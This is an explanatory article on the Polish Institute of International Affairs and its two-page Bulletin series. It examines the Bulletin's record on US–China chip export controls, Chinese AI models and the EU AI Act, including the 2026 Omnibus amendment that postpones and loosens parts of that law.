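# The PISM Bulletin: the Polish Institute of International Affairs on technology policy

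## What the PISM Bulletin is and how an issue is written

The *PISM Bulletin* is a series of short signed analyses of international affairs from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (Polski Instytut Spraw Międzynarodowych, PISM), a state-funded think tank in Warsaw. It appears in Polish and English, and an issue normally has one author and fills two pages. The institute's analysts still cover older subjects such as Russia, Ukraine and European security, but they now also write regularly about technology: the contest between the United States and China over computer chips and artificial intelligence, the European Union's rules for AI and online platforms, and Poland's dependence on American suppliers.

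The Bulletin's intended readers include the people who make Polish foreign policy, and the funding comes almost entirely from the Polish state. Both facts affect how one should read an issue, as does the format, which leaves little room for evidence.

### The institute

The Polish parliament founded PISM by an Act of 3 June 1947. One of the institute's duties under the Act, as translated in *The Polish Institute of International Affairs* (Wantoch-Rekowski, 2023), was to compile material for the chief executive authorities "in a form of bulletins". The present Bulletin series began much later. PISM closed in 1993, and an office inside the foreign ministry replaced it. A new Act of 20 December 1996 revived the institute as a separate legal person from the start of 1997 and gave it its predecessor's property.

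That Act, Kancelaria Sejmu's *Ustawa z dnia 20 grudnia 1996 r. o Polskim Instytucie Spraw Międzynarodowych* (1996), is still in force and lists seven duties. The institute has to:

- carry out research on international affairs;
- prepare analyses, expert opinions and forecasts;
- train people who work on Poland's foreign policy and international relations;
- spread knowledge of international relations among the Polish public;
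- keep up contacts with training, academic and political centres in Poland and abroad;
- maintain a specialist library open to readers;
- publish.

The prime minister sets the details by regulation. Under the 2016 version, Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie Prezesa Rady Ministrów w sprawie nadania statutu Polskiemu Instytutowi Spraw Międzynarodowych* (2016), PISM prepares analyses on its own initiative or for the president, the speakers of both chambers of parliament, the prime minister, and the ministers for foreign affairs, EU membership, the economy and defence. Other ministers, parliamentary committees and party groups may also request analyses, but PISM serves them only as far as it can. In 2016 this second group included the minister for digital affairs, who perhaps has the most obvious use for an analysis of AI law.

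The foreign minister has several powers over the institute. The minister runs the competition for director, whom the prime minister then appoints for five years. The minister also appoints and dismisses the twelve members of the institute's council, which approves the institute's yearly work plan, and approves a separate plan for analyses that serve the minister's own tasks. Under Article 10 of the Act, in the text that Kancelaria Sejmu publishes, formal supervision is limited to checking whether the institute follows the law and its statute. Neither the Act nor the statute gives the minister a right to approve what an analyst publishes on the institute's own initiative.

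The stronger tie is financial. *Wykonanie budżetu państwa w 2024 r* (2025), by Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK), reported that a state grant of PLN 20.4 million made up 93.3% of the institute's revenue in 2024. The foreign ministry paid it in four instalments. In 2023 the share was 94% and the institute had 81 full-time posts, according to NIK's *Wykonanie budżetu państwa w 2023 r* (2024). The grant was PLN 11.8 million in 2020. Sławomir Dębski, the director until June 2024, told the auditors that the reasons for the rise included inflation, the cost of cybersecurity, a new annual conference and the opening of offices in Brussels, Berlin and Washington.

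Before his second spell as head of the institute, Dębski (2015) wrote a programme for it, *Koncepcja funkcjonowania i rozwoju Polskiego Instytutu Spraw Międzynarodowych*. He proposed that at least a third of the budget should come from sources other than the grant, such as training, book sales and research projects. In 2024 those sources brought in under 7%.

Wantoch-Rekowski doubts that the institute needs to exist. He argues that most of its tasks duplicate the work of universities, that more than two-thirds of its spending goes on pay and related costs, and that the foreign ministry could do the same work itself. His argument has some force on public finance grounds, but he leaves out a point Dębski had stressed eight years earlier, that the law often restricts other state analytical bodies from joining public debate on foreign policy, whereas PISM has a duty to take part in it. A ministry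 could produce two-page analyses, but it is much less likely to publish one that criticises the government's line.

PISM's analysts sometimes criticise policies that the Polish government favours. In June 2026, *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* (Wójtowicz 2026) criticised an EU amendment that postpones and loosens parts of the Union's AI law, and named Poland among the governments that favour deregulation. This is evidence against treating the Bulletin as a government mouthpiece, though one issue cannot show how much freedom the analysts have on more sensitive subjects, such as relations with Washington or the conduct of a serving minister. *The Polish Institute of International Affairs*, a profile on the European research network site nonproliferation.eu, places the institute "between the world of politics and independent analysis", which seems about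 right.

The current director is Jarosław Ćwiek-Karpowicz, a political scientist who works on energy and Russia. The foreign ministry announced the competition board's choice in October 2024, in gov.pl's *Result of competition for PISM director* (2024), and he took office on 1 December. He had previously worked at PISM and as an economic counsellor at the Polish embassies in Riga and Tel Aviv and at Poland's mission to the OECD in Paris. Careers like his, which combine research and diplomacy, are another link between the institute and the ministry.

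### The two-page format

The Bulletin has existed since 2001. PISM's *Bulletin, 2025*, in the institute's digital library, describes it as a periodical written by the institute's research staff and published often but on no fixed schedule. According to Dębski's programme, the series was meant to give the people who shape foreign policy a shared knowledge of current problems. He wanted to keep it and add special editions for a narrower circle of officials, which would require the institute to regain access to classified information. He also wanted PISM's analyses in general to contain less description, more explanation of what events mean for Poland, and recommendations that set out alternative courses of action for decision-makers.

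Every issue has the same structure and is well under 2,000 words long. The heading gives a double number, the date, the title and the author's name. A summary of a few sentences gives the main judgement, so that a hurried reader can stop there. The body is divided into short blocks with bold labels, and the last block is labelled "Conclusions" or something similar. A list of editors, starting with the director, is at the bottom of the second page.

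Wójtowicz's issue on the AI amendment is a fair example. It moves from the political background to the existing law, the changes, and then her conclusions, which take up roughly a fifth of the text. The conclusions only assess the amendment. She judges that it lacked a proper impact study, helps large American firms more than European ones, and weakens the EU's ability to set rules that others copy. She makes no recommendation to Warsaw and mentions Poland once.

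The other common type of ending appears in *China reacts to new dynamics in US foreign policy* (Przychodniak, 2026), an issue from February 2026. After two pages on Venezuela, Greenland and Taiwan, it closes by advising "the EU and Poland" to use their economic and security instruments against China more decisively. Where the member states cannot agree, it recommends that a coalition of willing states act without the rest. This advice is closer to what Dębski had asked for, although it takes up only one sentence. Przychodniak does not say which instruments he means, what they would cost or which states might join.

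Two pages also leave little space for evidence. Neither issue has footnotes, and the links in both lead only to PISM's own publications. Wójtowicz, for example, reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels has grown by more than 33% in two years, to EUR 151 million a year. She credits the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory but does not name or link to its report. This may not matter much to an official who knows the author, but for other readers an issue is best taken as an informed judgement whose evidence they have to find elsewhere.

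The forecasts are similarly vague. Przychodniak predicts that China will step up its criticism of the United States "in the short term" and will "ultimately" press Donald Trump's administration for talks on Taiwan. He gives no probability or deadline for either prediction. Such forecasts can still be compared with later events, but readers may disagree about whether they came true.

### Bulletin, Spotlight and Policy Paper

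PISM publishes two other series that readers easily confuse with the Bulletin. A Spotlight (*Komentarz* in Polish) is a shorter, quicker set of questions and answers about an event of the last few days. A Policy Paper is longer than a Bulletin and has room for data and detailed recommendations.

The series can be told apart by their numbering. European Sources Online's *Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM)* lists a Bulletin of 13 January 2023 on Russian espionage as number 5 (2124), and a comment of 20 January on Germany's change of defence minister as Spotlight 2/2023. Policy Papers have a single running number. CEEOL's *PISM Polish Institute of International Affairs*, a page of an online library for Central and Eastern European research, lists them up to no. 213, a small fraction of the Bulletin's total. Several Policy Papers deal with technology, including no. 171 on China,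 5G and value chains, no. 197 on internet platforms and no. 208 on laws that require firms to store data inside a country.

The difference matters to readers judging an argument. A Spotlight is a first reaction, while a Bulletin is a considered view that leaves out most of the supporting analysis. Readers can look for that analysis in a Policy Paper.

### How many issues appear each year

Readers can work out the Bulletin's output from its double issue numbers. In "No. 39 (2671)", 39 is the issue's place in its year and 2671 is its place in the whole series. Subtracting 39 from 2671 gives the total number of issues published by the end of the previous year.

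| Issue | Date | Subtraction | Total at the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 135 (1831) | July 2021 | 1831 − 135 = 1696 | 2020 |
| No. 77 (1994) | May 2022 | 1994 − 77 = 1917 | 2021 |
| No. 51 (2170) | April 2023 | 2170 − 51 = 2119 | 2022 |
| No. 37 (2538) | March 2025 | 2538 − 37 = 2501 | 2024 |
| No. 15 (2647) | February 2026 | 2647 − 15 = 2632 | 2025 |

The gap between one year-end total and the next is the output of the time between them:

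- 2021: 1917 − 1696 = 221 issues
- 2022: 2119 − 1917 = 202 issues
- 2023 and 2024 together: 2501 − 2119 = 382 issues, or 191 a year on average
- 2025: 2632 − 2501 = 131 issues

No. 39 of 2026 came out on 26 June, a pace that would give about 80 issues over the full year.

All this assumes that PISM numbers the series without gaps or repeats. Two checks support this assumption. The January 2023 issue on espionage and the April 2023 issue give the same total for the end of 2022 (2124 − 5 = 2119), and no. 39 and no. 15 of 2026 give the same total for the end of 2025 (2671 − 39 = 2632).

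On these figures, the Bulletin published about two-fifths fewer issues in 2025 than in 2021, and the decline has continued into 2026. The cause is unclear. Dębski told NIK's auditors that the institute's output of analyses dipped in 2023 because interest in Russia's war against Ukraine had slackened and staff were spending more time on books and longer articles. He was speaking mainly of Spotlights, a different series, so this does not necessarily explain the Bulletin's decline two years later.

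The Bulletin made up about 27% of PISM's analytical texts in 2023 and 2024 combined, if each Bulletin counts as one text. NIK counted 685 such texts in 2023 and 714 in 2024. These texts count toward a yearly target of 1,000 texts and consultations. NIK noted that PISM had no separate procedure for judging how effective its work was.

### The technology authors and their terms

In 2015 Dębski proposed four research areas: the EU, NATO, Eastern Europe and the use of economic instruments. Technology was not among them, but a few analysts with different specialties have since taken it up. Aleksandra Wójtowicz writes on digital policy and AI. Damian Wnukowski, who is also one of the Bulletin's editors, covers chips and trade, and Marcin Przychodniak covers China. Marta Makowska wrote earlier issues on the rules for online platforms. Because there are so few authors, several issues that agree with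 one another may reflect one person's settled view more than the institute's position.

The AI Act, a term that recurs in their work, is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which sets duties according to the risk a system poses. As Wójtowicz explains, it bans some uses, such as the automated "social scoring" of citizens, and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as those that sift job applicants or decide who may receive public benefits. Systems that might mislead people, such as chatbots, mainly have to make clear that the user is dealing with a machine.

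Advanced chips are the most capable processors on the market. They include the graphics processors, or GPUs, on which developers train AI models.

Export controls are rules that forbid selling listed goods or technology to certain countries, or require the seller to get a licence first. A government that applies them to advanced chips can limit how much computing power a rival has for AI and how much friendly countries may buy.

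## Export controls and the US–China contest over chips and AI

PISM's analysts made their case for export controls over several years and several issues. Put together, it runs like this:

- China cannot make the most advanced chips.
- The machines for making them come from a few countries, all of them allies of the United States.
- If those countries refuse to sell, China's economy and army will develop more slowly.
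- A China short of chips will also find it harder to help Russia or attack Taiwan.

The Bulletin's claims about chips and machines have mostly held up, but there is much weaker support for those about Russia and Taiwan. By 2025, one Bulletin author doubted that the export controls were working.

### The case in 2021 and 2023

In *A Technological Arms Race*, written during the worldwide chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, Szydłowski (2021) judged that the United States was "emerging victorious" from its technology race with China. Taiwanese and South Korean firms held 83% of the chip production market. Only Taiwan's TSMC could produce chips at 3 nanometres (nm), while Chinese factories had reached 14–16 nm. These figures are labels for manufacturing generations, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same space. Szydłowski expected China to need at least a decade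 to develop 3 nm production and to remain "entirely dependent" on foreign technology for advanced chips until then.

At that time American restrictions applied mainly to particular companies, such as the telecoms firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences for sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China as a whole. The rule also covered foreign firms whose products contain American components.

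Wnukowski (2023), in *Building a Coalition*, gives the Bulletin's fullest argument for this policy. He describes the American aim as limiting China's ability to make and use chips below 10 nm. The United States could not achieve this alone, because the Dutch company ASML makes the best machines for lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and Japanese firms make other essential equipment. Wnukowski therefore gives great weight to the announcements in March 2023 that the Netherlands would require licences for ASML's advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and that Japan would require them for 23 types of equipment. Dutch sales to China of the more powerful extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines had already stopped in 2019.

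He cited two signs of pressure on China. Its chip imports in January and February 2023 were 27% lower than a year earlier, which he said was partly due to the licences. The government had aimed for factories in China to make 40% of the chips the country used by 2020, but in 2021 they made only 16%, and Chinese-owned firms made only 6%.

The fall of more than a quarter in all chip imports, over only two months, is weak evidence of the American licences' effect and probably had other causes as well. The licences covered advanced chips, whereas older "legacy" chips of 28 nm and above make up more than 70% of the world's processors, according to *A siege broken?*, a 2024 study by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), another Warsaw institute.

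The production figure is sounder. According to OSW, Chinese manufacturers met 7% of domestic demand in 2021, close to Wnukowski's 6%. Both figures are far below the "about 30% of demand" given in Szydłowski's 2021 issue. He cites no source for this, and Wnukowski does not mention the discrepancy. Anyone who read only that issue would have thought China was considerably closer to its target than it was.

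### Chinese chipmaking since 2021

SMIC disproved part of Szydłowski's forecast within about two years. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made without EUV machines.

OSW thinks that SMIC probably did this with older machines, at a higher cost. Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, explains that the older DUV machines print with 193 nm light, while EUV machines use 13.5 nm light, which can draw much finer lines. A chipmaker with only DUV can still produce fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra step adds cost and another chance of misalignment. OSW cites an estimate that a 7 nm process using this method has a yield of only 15%. A Western company would struggle to sell such chips at a profit, but SMIC can keep making them because the Chinese state covers much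 of the cost.

Progress since then has been modest. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro was the most advanced Chinese-made chip when it appeared in late 2025, and Lee cites an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it performed about as well as a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Szydłowski's decade runs until 2031, and nothing so far contradicts what he wrote about 3 nm, but he was wrong to treat everything between 14 nm and 3 nm as equally out of reach.

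Chipmaking machines remain China's main weakness. ASML is still the only manufacturer of EUV systems, and China's EUV prototype is years from production. The Straits Times reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) that a Chinese state-owned company has begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, which use a layer of water to sharpen the image. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. The Straits Times' source said the Chinese machines also need more testing and are far from matching ASML's.

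So the PISM Bulletin was right about the technical obstacle. China can partly work around it, with drawbacks, but has not yet removed it.

### How far the allies went along

Wnukowski wrote that the policy's effectiveness would "largely depend on cooperation with other countries". That cooperation came slowly. The Dutch rules took effect only in September 2023, and OSW reports that ASML kept obtaining export licences for restricted DUV machines until the end of that year. Chinese companies used the time to stock up. Their imports of Dutch lithography systems in September 2023 were 1,850% higher than a year earlier, and China accounted for 46% of ASML's sales in that quarter.

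By the first half of 2026, China's share of ASML's sales had fallen to about 16%. Some of the decline may reflect ASML's growth elsewhere, but it suggests that the Dutch restrictions now have some effect, after a delay that let China build up reserves.

Chinese buyers did the same with other goods. *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China, describes reports that Huawei had stockpiled South Korean high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need in large amounts, before controls on it took effect. Announcing a restriction months in advance, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023, encourages such stockpiling.

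Wnukowski also warned that chips might reach China through third countries, which was probably his most accurate observation. According to OSW, Chinese firms got around the controls by setting up shell companies and repeatedly renaming them, labelling shipments as waste parts, and renting computing power from cloud providers that the rules did not directly affect.

Renting was still possible more than three years after his issue. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes a Singapore-based company, Megaspeed International, that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. There are also suspicions that it diverted Nvidia chips to China itself. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department finally restricted remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote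 Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies with headquarters in China.
- Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

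The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 system that set three tiers of access to advanced chips. Donald Trump's administration had declined to enforce the framework.

### DeepSeek and the doubts of 2025

The Bulletin's tone had changed by April 2025. In *Perspektywy polityki Donalda Trumpa w zakresie rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w USA*, an issue on Trump's AI policy, Wójtowicz (2025) concluded that DeepSeek cast doubt on whether limits on chip exports would hold back Chinese AI. The Chinese model had achieved results similar to ChatGPT's, although its developers had worked without Nvidia's latest generation of chips. She predicted that American pressure would drive independent AI development outside the United States.

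Chinese models have continued to improve. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "likely the most capable Chinese model" in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. He also considered it the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. By Mozilla's estimate, the US lead is far short of the year or more that Wójtowicz had described as the Trump administration's goal.

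The gap is larger in some fields. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the American and British governments' AI testing institutes of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. One test measures whether a model told of a software flaw can develop a complete working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Moonshot had presented K3 as comparable to the best American systems. Cyber capability is only one measure, but it is among those that matter most to the governments imposing the controls.

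DeepSeek is also weaker evidence against controls than Wójtowicz suggests. A model built without Nvidia's newest chips may still depend on older or modified ones. OSW reports that Nvidia repeatedly redesigned its products to satisfy the export rules with almost no change in their AI performance. According to MERICS, DeepSeek considered the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's best chip, inadequate for training. DeepSeek's success may therefore show that the controls had loopholes, which is as much an argument for tightening them as for giving them up.

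Her comparison of models also went too far. She wrote that other countries were building models that performed at least as well in tests as the most advanced American ones. Chinese models had made impressive progress but had not reached parity. In March 2025, a few weeks before her issue, DeepSeek's R1 ranked sixth in Chatbot Arena, which is based on blind votes by users. Five of the top 20 entries were Chinese, and MERICS lists the rest as models from leading Western companies.

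The Polish text also misidentifies one of the investors in Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres. It names "saudyjski fundusz MTX", a Saudi fund called MTX, but the investor is MGX, from Abu Dhabi. The error does not affect the argument.

Wójtowicz (2025) returned to the subject in a July Spotlight, *USA przedstawiły plan działania dla AI*, which discusses America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme for keeping the American lead in AI. The plan combines light regulation and faster construction of data centres with a push to export American technology. Foreign governments would negotiate individual agreements and take a complete package of chips, servers, cloud services, models and applications. Wójtowicz argued that the packages would make buyers more dependent on the United States and that buyers might have to adapt their regulations to American standards,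 which could weaken the EU's digital laws. But open opposition could damage Poland's relations with Washington and the EU's position in negotiations. She thought the packages would strengthen the United States if other countries accepted them, but might also speed up independent work in the EU and China.

Wnukowski wanted the United States and its allies to weaken a rival by refusing to sell to it, whereas the Action Plan is meant to gain influence over other countries by selling them as much as possible. In 2026 Washington tried something similar with China.

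### US chip sales to China in 2026

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, though not the company's best. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the United States began reviewing H200 export applications individually in January 2026, approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and imposed a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve sales faster.

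Beijing then restricted the imports. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne attributes the restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies need more computing power.

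None of the PISM issues discussed here predicted this. Szydłowski and Wnukowski assumed that China would buy whatever it could get, so the main question was how much the United States and its allies would withhold. Szydłowski did note that American technology companies lobbied against the restrictions and often obtained looser rules or exemptions, and the H200 decision came after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

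Wójtowicz's prediction that American pressure would encourage independent development looks more accurate. Associated Press' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports Huang's estimate that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share was 34% and Huawei's was 28%, according to the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). In 2024, Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips, while Nvidia sold more than a million of a single model in China.

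American pressure only partly explains China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips. China started a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014 and set self-sufficiency targets in 2015, years before the broad US controls. MERICS concludes that the controls reinforced Beijing's conviction that depending on the United States was dangerous. The controls also helped Chinese chipmakers commercially by keeping their strongest competitor away from customers who would otherwise have preferred it.

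Market share is also a poor measure of quality. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. MERICS explains some of the reasons. Chinese designers all competed for SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity, of which Huawei had access to as much as 70%. Huawei's chips crashed often, and its software was much less mature than Nvidia's, so developers were reluctant to switch. These findings date from 2025, and Huawei may have fixed some of the problems since.

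The controls seem to have slowed China's access to computing power while giving it a stronger reason, and a protected market, to build its own chip industry. A delay of a few years is very valuable to the United States if the next few years of AI are decisive, but if the contest lasts for decades, the stronger Chinese industry may matter more.

### The army, Russia and Taiwan

Wnukowski supported controls mainly for military reasons, but he had the least evidence for these. He did not name any Chinese weapon or military programme that a lack of chips had delayed, or estimate the size of the effect. Armed forces also need far fewer advanced chips than commercial AI companies, so a restriction that hurts Alibaba may still leave the Chinese army with enough.

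Wnukowski argued that controls would make it harder for China to supply Russia with chips and other goods that have both civilian and military uses. But the American controls apply to advanced chips, and OSW points out that rockets, radars and drones largely use legacy chips. China makes these in enormous numbers. OSW found that American pressure had also pushed the Chinese government to invest more in them, so the controls may have increased the supply of the chips most useful to Russia. Wnukowski did recommend restricting products with military uses in general, which could include older chips, but this would require much wider controls than those he praised.

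China shows little sign of having become more cautious about Russia. In his February 2026 issue, Przychodniak reported that Chinese officials saw the EU's demands that China limit support for Moscow as proof of EU weakness.

Export controls could either reduce or increase the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A shortage of advanced chips could make an invasion harder by slowing the modernisation of China's forces. But Szydłowski had noted that military action could cut China and everyone else off from TSMC's most advanced production. This gives Beijing a reason for restraint, and controls that already deny it those chips weaken that reason. Neither he nor Wnukowski considers this second effect.

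Przychodniak's account suggests that Beijing pays more attention to American resolve. China held military exercises after the United States agreed in December 2025 to sell weapons to Taiwan, and in February 2026 Xi hinted that he might cancel Trump's planned visit if the sales continued. Chinese officials also read new American strategy documents as a sign that Washington was less determined to defend the island. The issue covers trade talks and the easing of economic disputes at the 2025 summit, but does not mention chips, AI or export controls. This omission is significant because the United States had loosened its H200 export rules only a month earlier, and that decision supports Przychodniak's point that Beijing saw opportunities in Trump's transactional approach.

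### The advice to the EU

Wnukowski recommended that the EU and the United States coordinate both chip research and export restrictions. He added that controls might encourage European companies to diversify, reducing China's economic leverage over the EU. OSW similarly concluded a year later that further American measures would work only with support from allies such as the Netherlands and Japan.

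The advice made sense in 2023, when Washington was steadily tightening its rules. It is harder to follow when Washington restricts a chip, approves it for sale, and then closes a different loophole, all within about a year. A European government that asks its companies to give up Chinese customers needs assurance that American companies will not take their place. Wnukowski saw that China might retaliate against countries that joined the controls, but he did not discuss the risk that the United States might reverse its policy.

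OSW also raised a danger that he had left out, which was that the controls encouraged China to make more of the legacy chips on which European carmakers depend. In 2024 OSW estimated that, if all the planned Chinese factories opened within two years, China's share of world production could reach around 40% for 20–40 nm chips and more than 50% for 50–180 nm chips over the next three to five years. It warned that cheap, subsidised Chinese chips could undermine investment in European plants, including the one TSMC planned in Dresden. The EU would therefore need a policy for the older chips that its industry uses most, as well as coordination with Washington on advanced ones.

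## EU rules on AI and platforms, and the EU's AI strategy

The EU depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, but it can set rules that foreign companies have to follow if they want European customers. PISM's analysts value this power and have usually supported the rules, though their view of how the rules affect European firms has changed. In 2021 two Bulletin authors warned that a strict AI law could make these firms less competitive, while in June 2026 another author argued that loosening the same law would harm them.

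### The AI Act's risk tiers

The AI Act's bans, heavy duties and transparency rules correspond to the top three of four risk tiers, which depend mostly on what people use a system for:

- Unacceptable risk: to banned uses such as social scoring, the 2026 amendment added systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.
- High risk: some of these systems work in listed fields such as recruitment and credit scoring, and others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices.
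- Limited risk: besides chatbots, this tier includes content generators, whose output needs a label.
- Minimal risk: spam filters and similar tools face almost no duties.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The bans and the general-purpose rules already applied by November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed the 2026 amendment. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027.

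### The Brussels effect and the Digital Services Act

The Brussels effect is the tendency of EU rules to become standards that firms and states elsewhere follow. *EU Agrees the Digital Services Act* (Makowska, 2022) described two ways this can happen. A global company may find it cheaper to apply one set of rules everywhere than to run a separate system for Europe. Other governments may pass similar laws, as she says happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

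Makowska wrote about the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on illegal content and systemic risks on online platforms. Its strictest duties fall on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, which must assess and reduce the risks they create and give regulators and researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Makowska doubted enforcement would be easy, because the law did not clearly divide the work between the Commission and national authorities. She was more confident that the law would spread, and thought other countries could not openly criticise a measure meant to protect users.

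In February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance said in Munich that EU rules on content moderation violated freedom of expression, and Trump's administration threatened to retaliate against countries that fined American companies. Wójtowicz (2025) wrote in *U.S. and EU Clash over Regulation of Digital Content Moderation* that the dispute might lead to record fines for Meta and X, the temporary suspension of a platform in the EU, and new American tariffs. She also warned that the EU might make concessions that weakened the Digital Services Act (DSA).

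Her evidence for the Brussels effect was thin. She named Britain's Online Safety Act as a law that followed the EU's, but Makowska's issue shows that Britain was already drafting it when the EU reached agreement on the DSA. Britain may have been responding to the same problem rather than copying the EU.

### The 2021 verdict on the draft AI law

In PISM's *EU Proposes Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), Kolarz and Szydłowski thought the Commission's draft might become a world standard, as the GDPR had. They considered the law necessary for protecting human rights but expected it to slow AI development in Europe. The criteria for high risk were vague, and the Commission could update the categories, which made it hard for companies to plan. Meeting the requirements would also cost so much that only large companies could easily enter the market.

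They also saw a limit to the Brussels effect. Foreign companies might withhold some services from Europe or build special models for it, in which case the EU's rules would not spread beyond the EU.

They advised fitting the law to what authorities could realistically enforce, funding more AI research and encouraging partners such as the United States to adopt similar standards. Later events supported the first recommendation. By 2025, both the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities that had to supervise those systems were late.

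### The 2026 amendment and the reasons for delay

The Commission responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones and loosens parts of the Act. The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, approved it later that month, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July.

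Wójtowicz published her Bulletin issue ten days after the Parliament's vote. Her case against the Omnibus has five premises:

- It moves the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.
- The EU passed it without a full impact assessment.
- The largest American providers gain most from it.
- European companies lose the predictable rules they had prepared for.
- The Brussels effect weakens, because the EU is undermining its own law.

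She gives the new dates correctly. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. She mentions only August 2026 as the original starting date, so a reader could think the product rules were delayed by two years. The delay is one year, because those rules were originally due in August 2027.

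The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted text of the Omnibus, justifies the delay by citing the lack of standards and authorities. Standards turn a broad duty, such as using suitable data, into specific steps that a company can take and an inspector can check. European companies had also asked for more time. The European AI Forum (EAIF, 2025), which represents start-ups and smaller firms, warned that even standards published in early 2026 would leave providers only a couple of months to apply them.

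Wójtowicz acknowledges that the standards were late but does not say what the EU should have done about it. Keeping the original date would have given companies legal duties without an agreed way to show they had met them.

### The missing impact assessment

The Commission admits that it did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the changes technical and said there were no real policy options to compare. It published a staff paper instead and estimated savings of about €297–433 million.

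The Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a policy brief from a Berlin think tank, gives good reasons to reject this defence. The Commission could at least have compared the delay with leaving the law alone, including the risks to people affected by high-risk systems in the meantime. The Commission also counted savings but not costs. For example, it expected companies to save €222.75 million a year by no longer having to train staff in using AI, but did not estimate what governments would spend on promoting such training instead. The final law kept a weaker form of the training duty, so companies will save less than that.

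The European Ombudsman investigated earlier complaints about three other proposals for which the Commission, citing urgency, had skipped impact assessments. The Delors Centre reports that the Ombudsman's preliminary finding in the case about corporate sustainability rules was maladministration.

Wójtowicz goes too far when she adds that the Commission acted "without the required public consultations". The Commission reports 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, 513 to a later call for evidence, and 106 from small and medium-sized firms. But the three spring consultations were mainly about other initiatives, and all these exercises ended before the Commission published its draft. The Delors Centre's phrase, "limited public consultations", is more accurate.

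### American and European companies

The claim that American companies gain most is central to Wójtowicz's argument but has the weakest support. She says that these companies lobbied hardest and that their models dominate high-risk uses, but she gives no figure for their share of those uses.

High-risk duties fall mainly on the company that provides the finished system. If a European firm sells recruitment software built on an American model, the European firm is the provider, so the delay helps it directly. Companies like OpenAI and Google also have duties as makers of general-purpose models, which the Omnibus did not postpone.

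Wójtowicz does not mention several provisions of the Omnibus. One is tougher on the largest companies. It gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in very large platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises and impose fines. Small and medium-sized companies get simpler paperwork, and some of their privileges now extend to slightly larger firms.

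She could make a stronger argument. Under the Act's grace period, a high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. Each month of delay gives companies more time to launch exempt systems. This favours companies with finished products and large sales forces, many of them American, although AI products change so often that the exemption may not last long. The Delors Centre also warns that looser rules may strengthen foreign companies in markets they already dominate.

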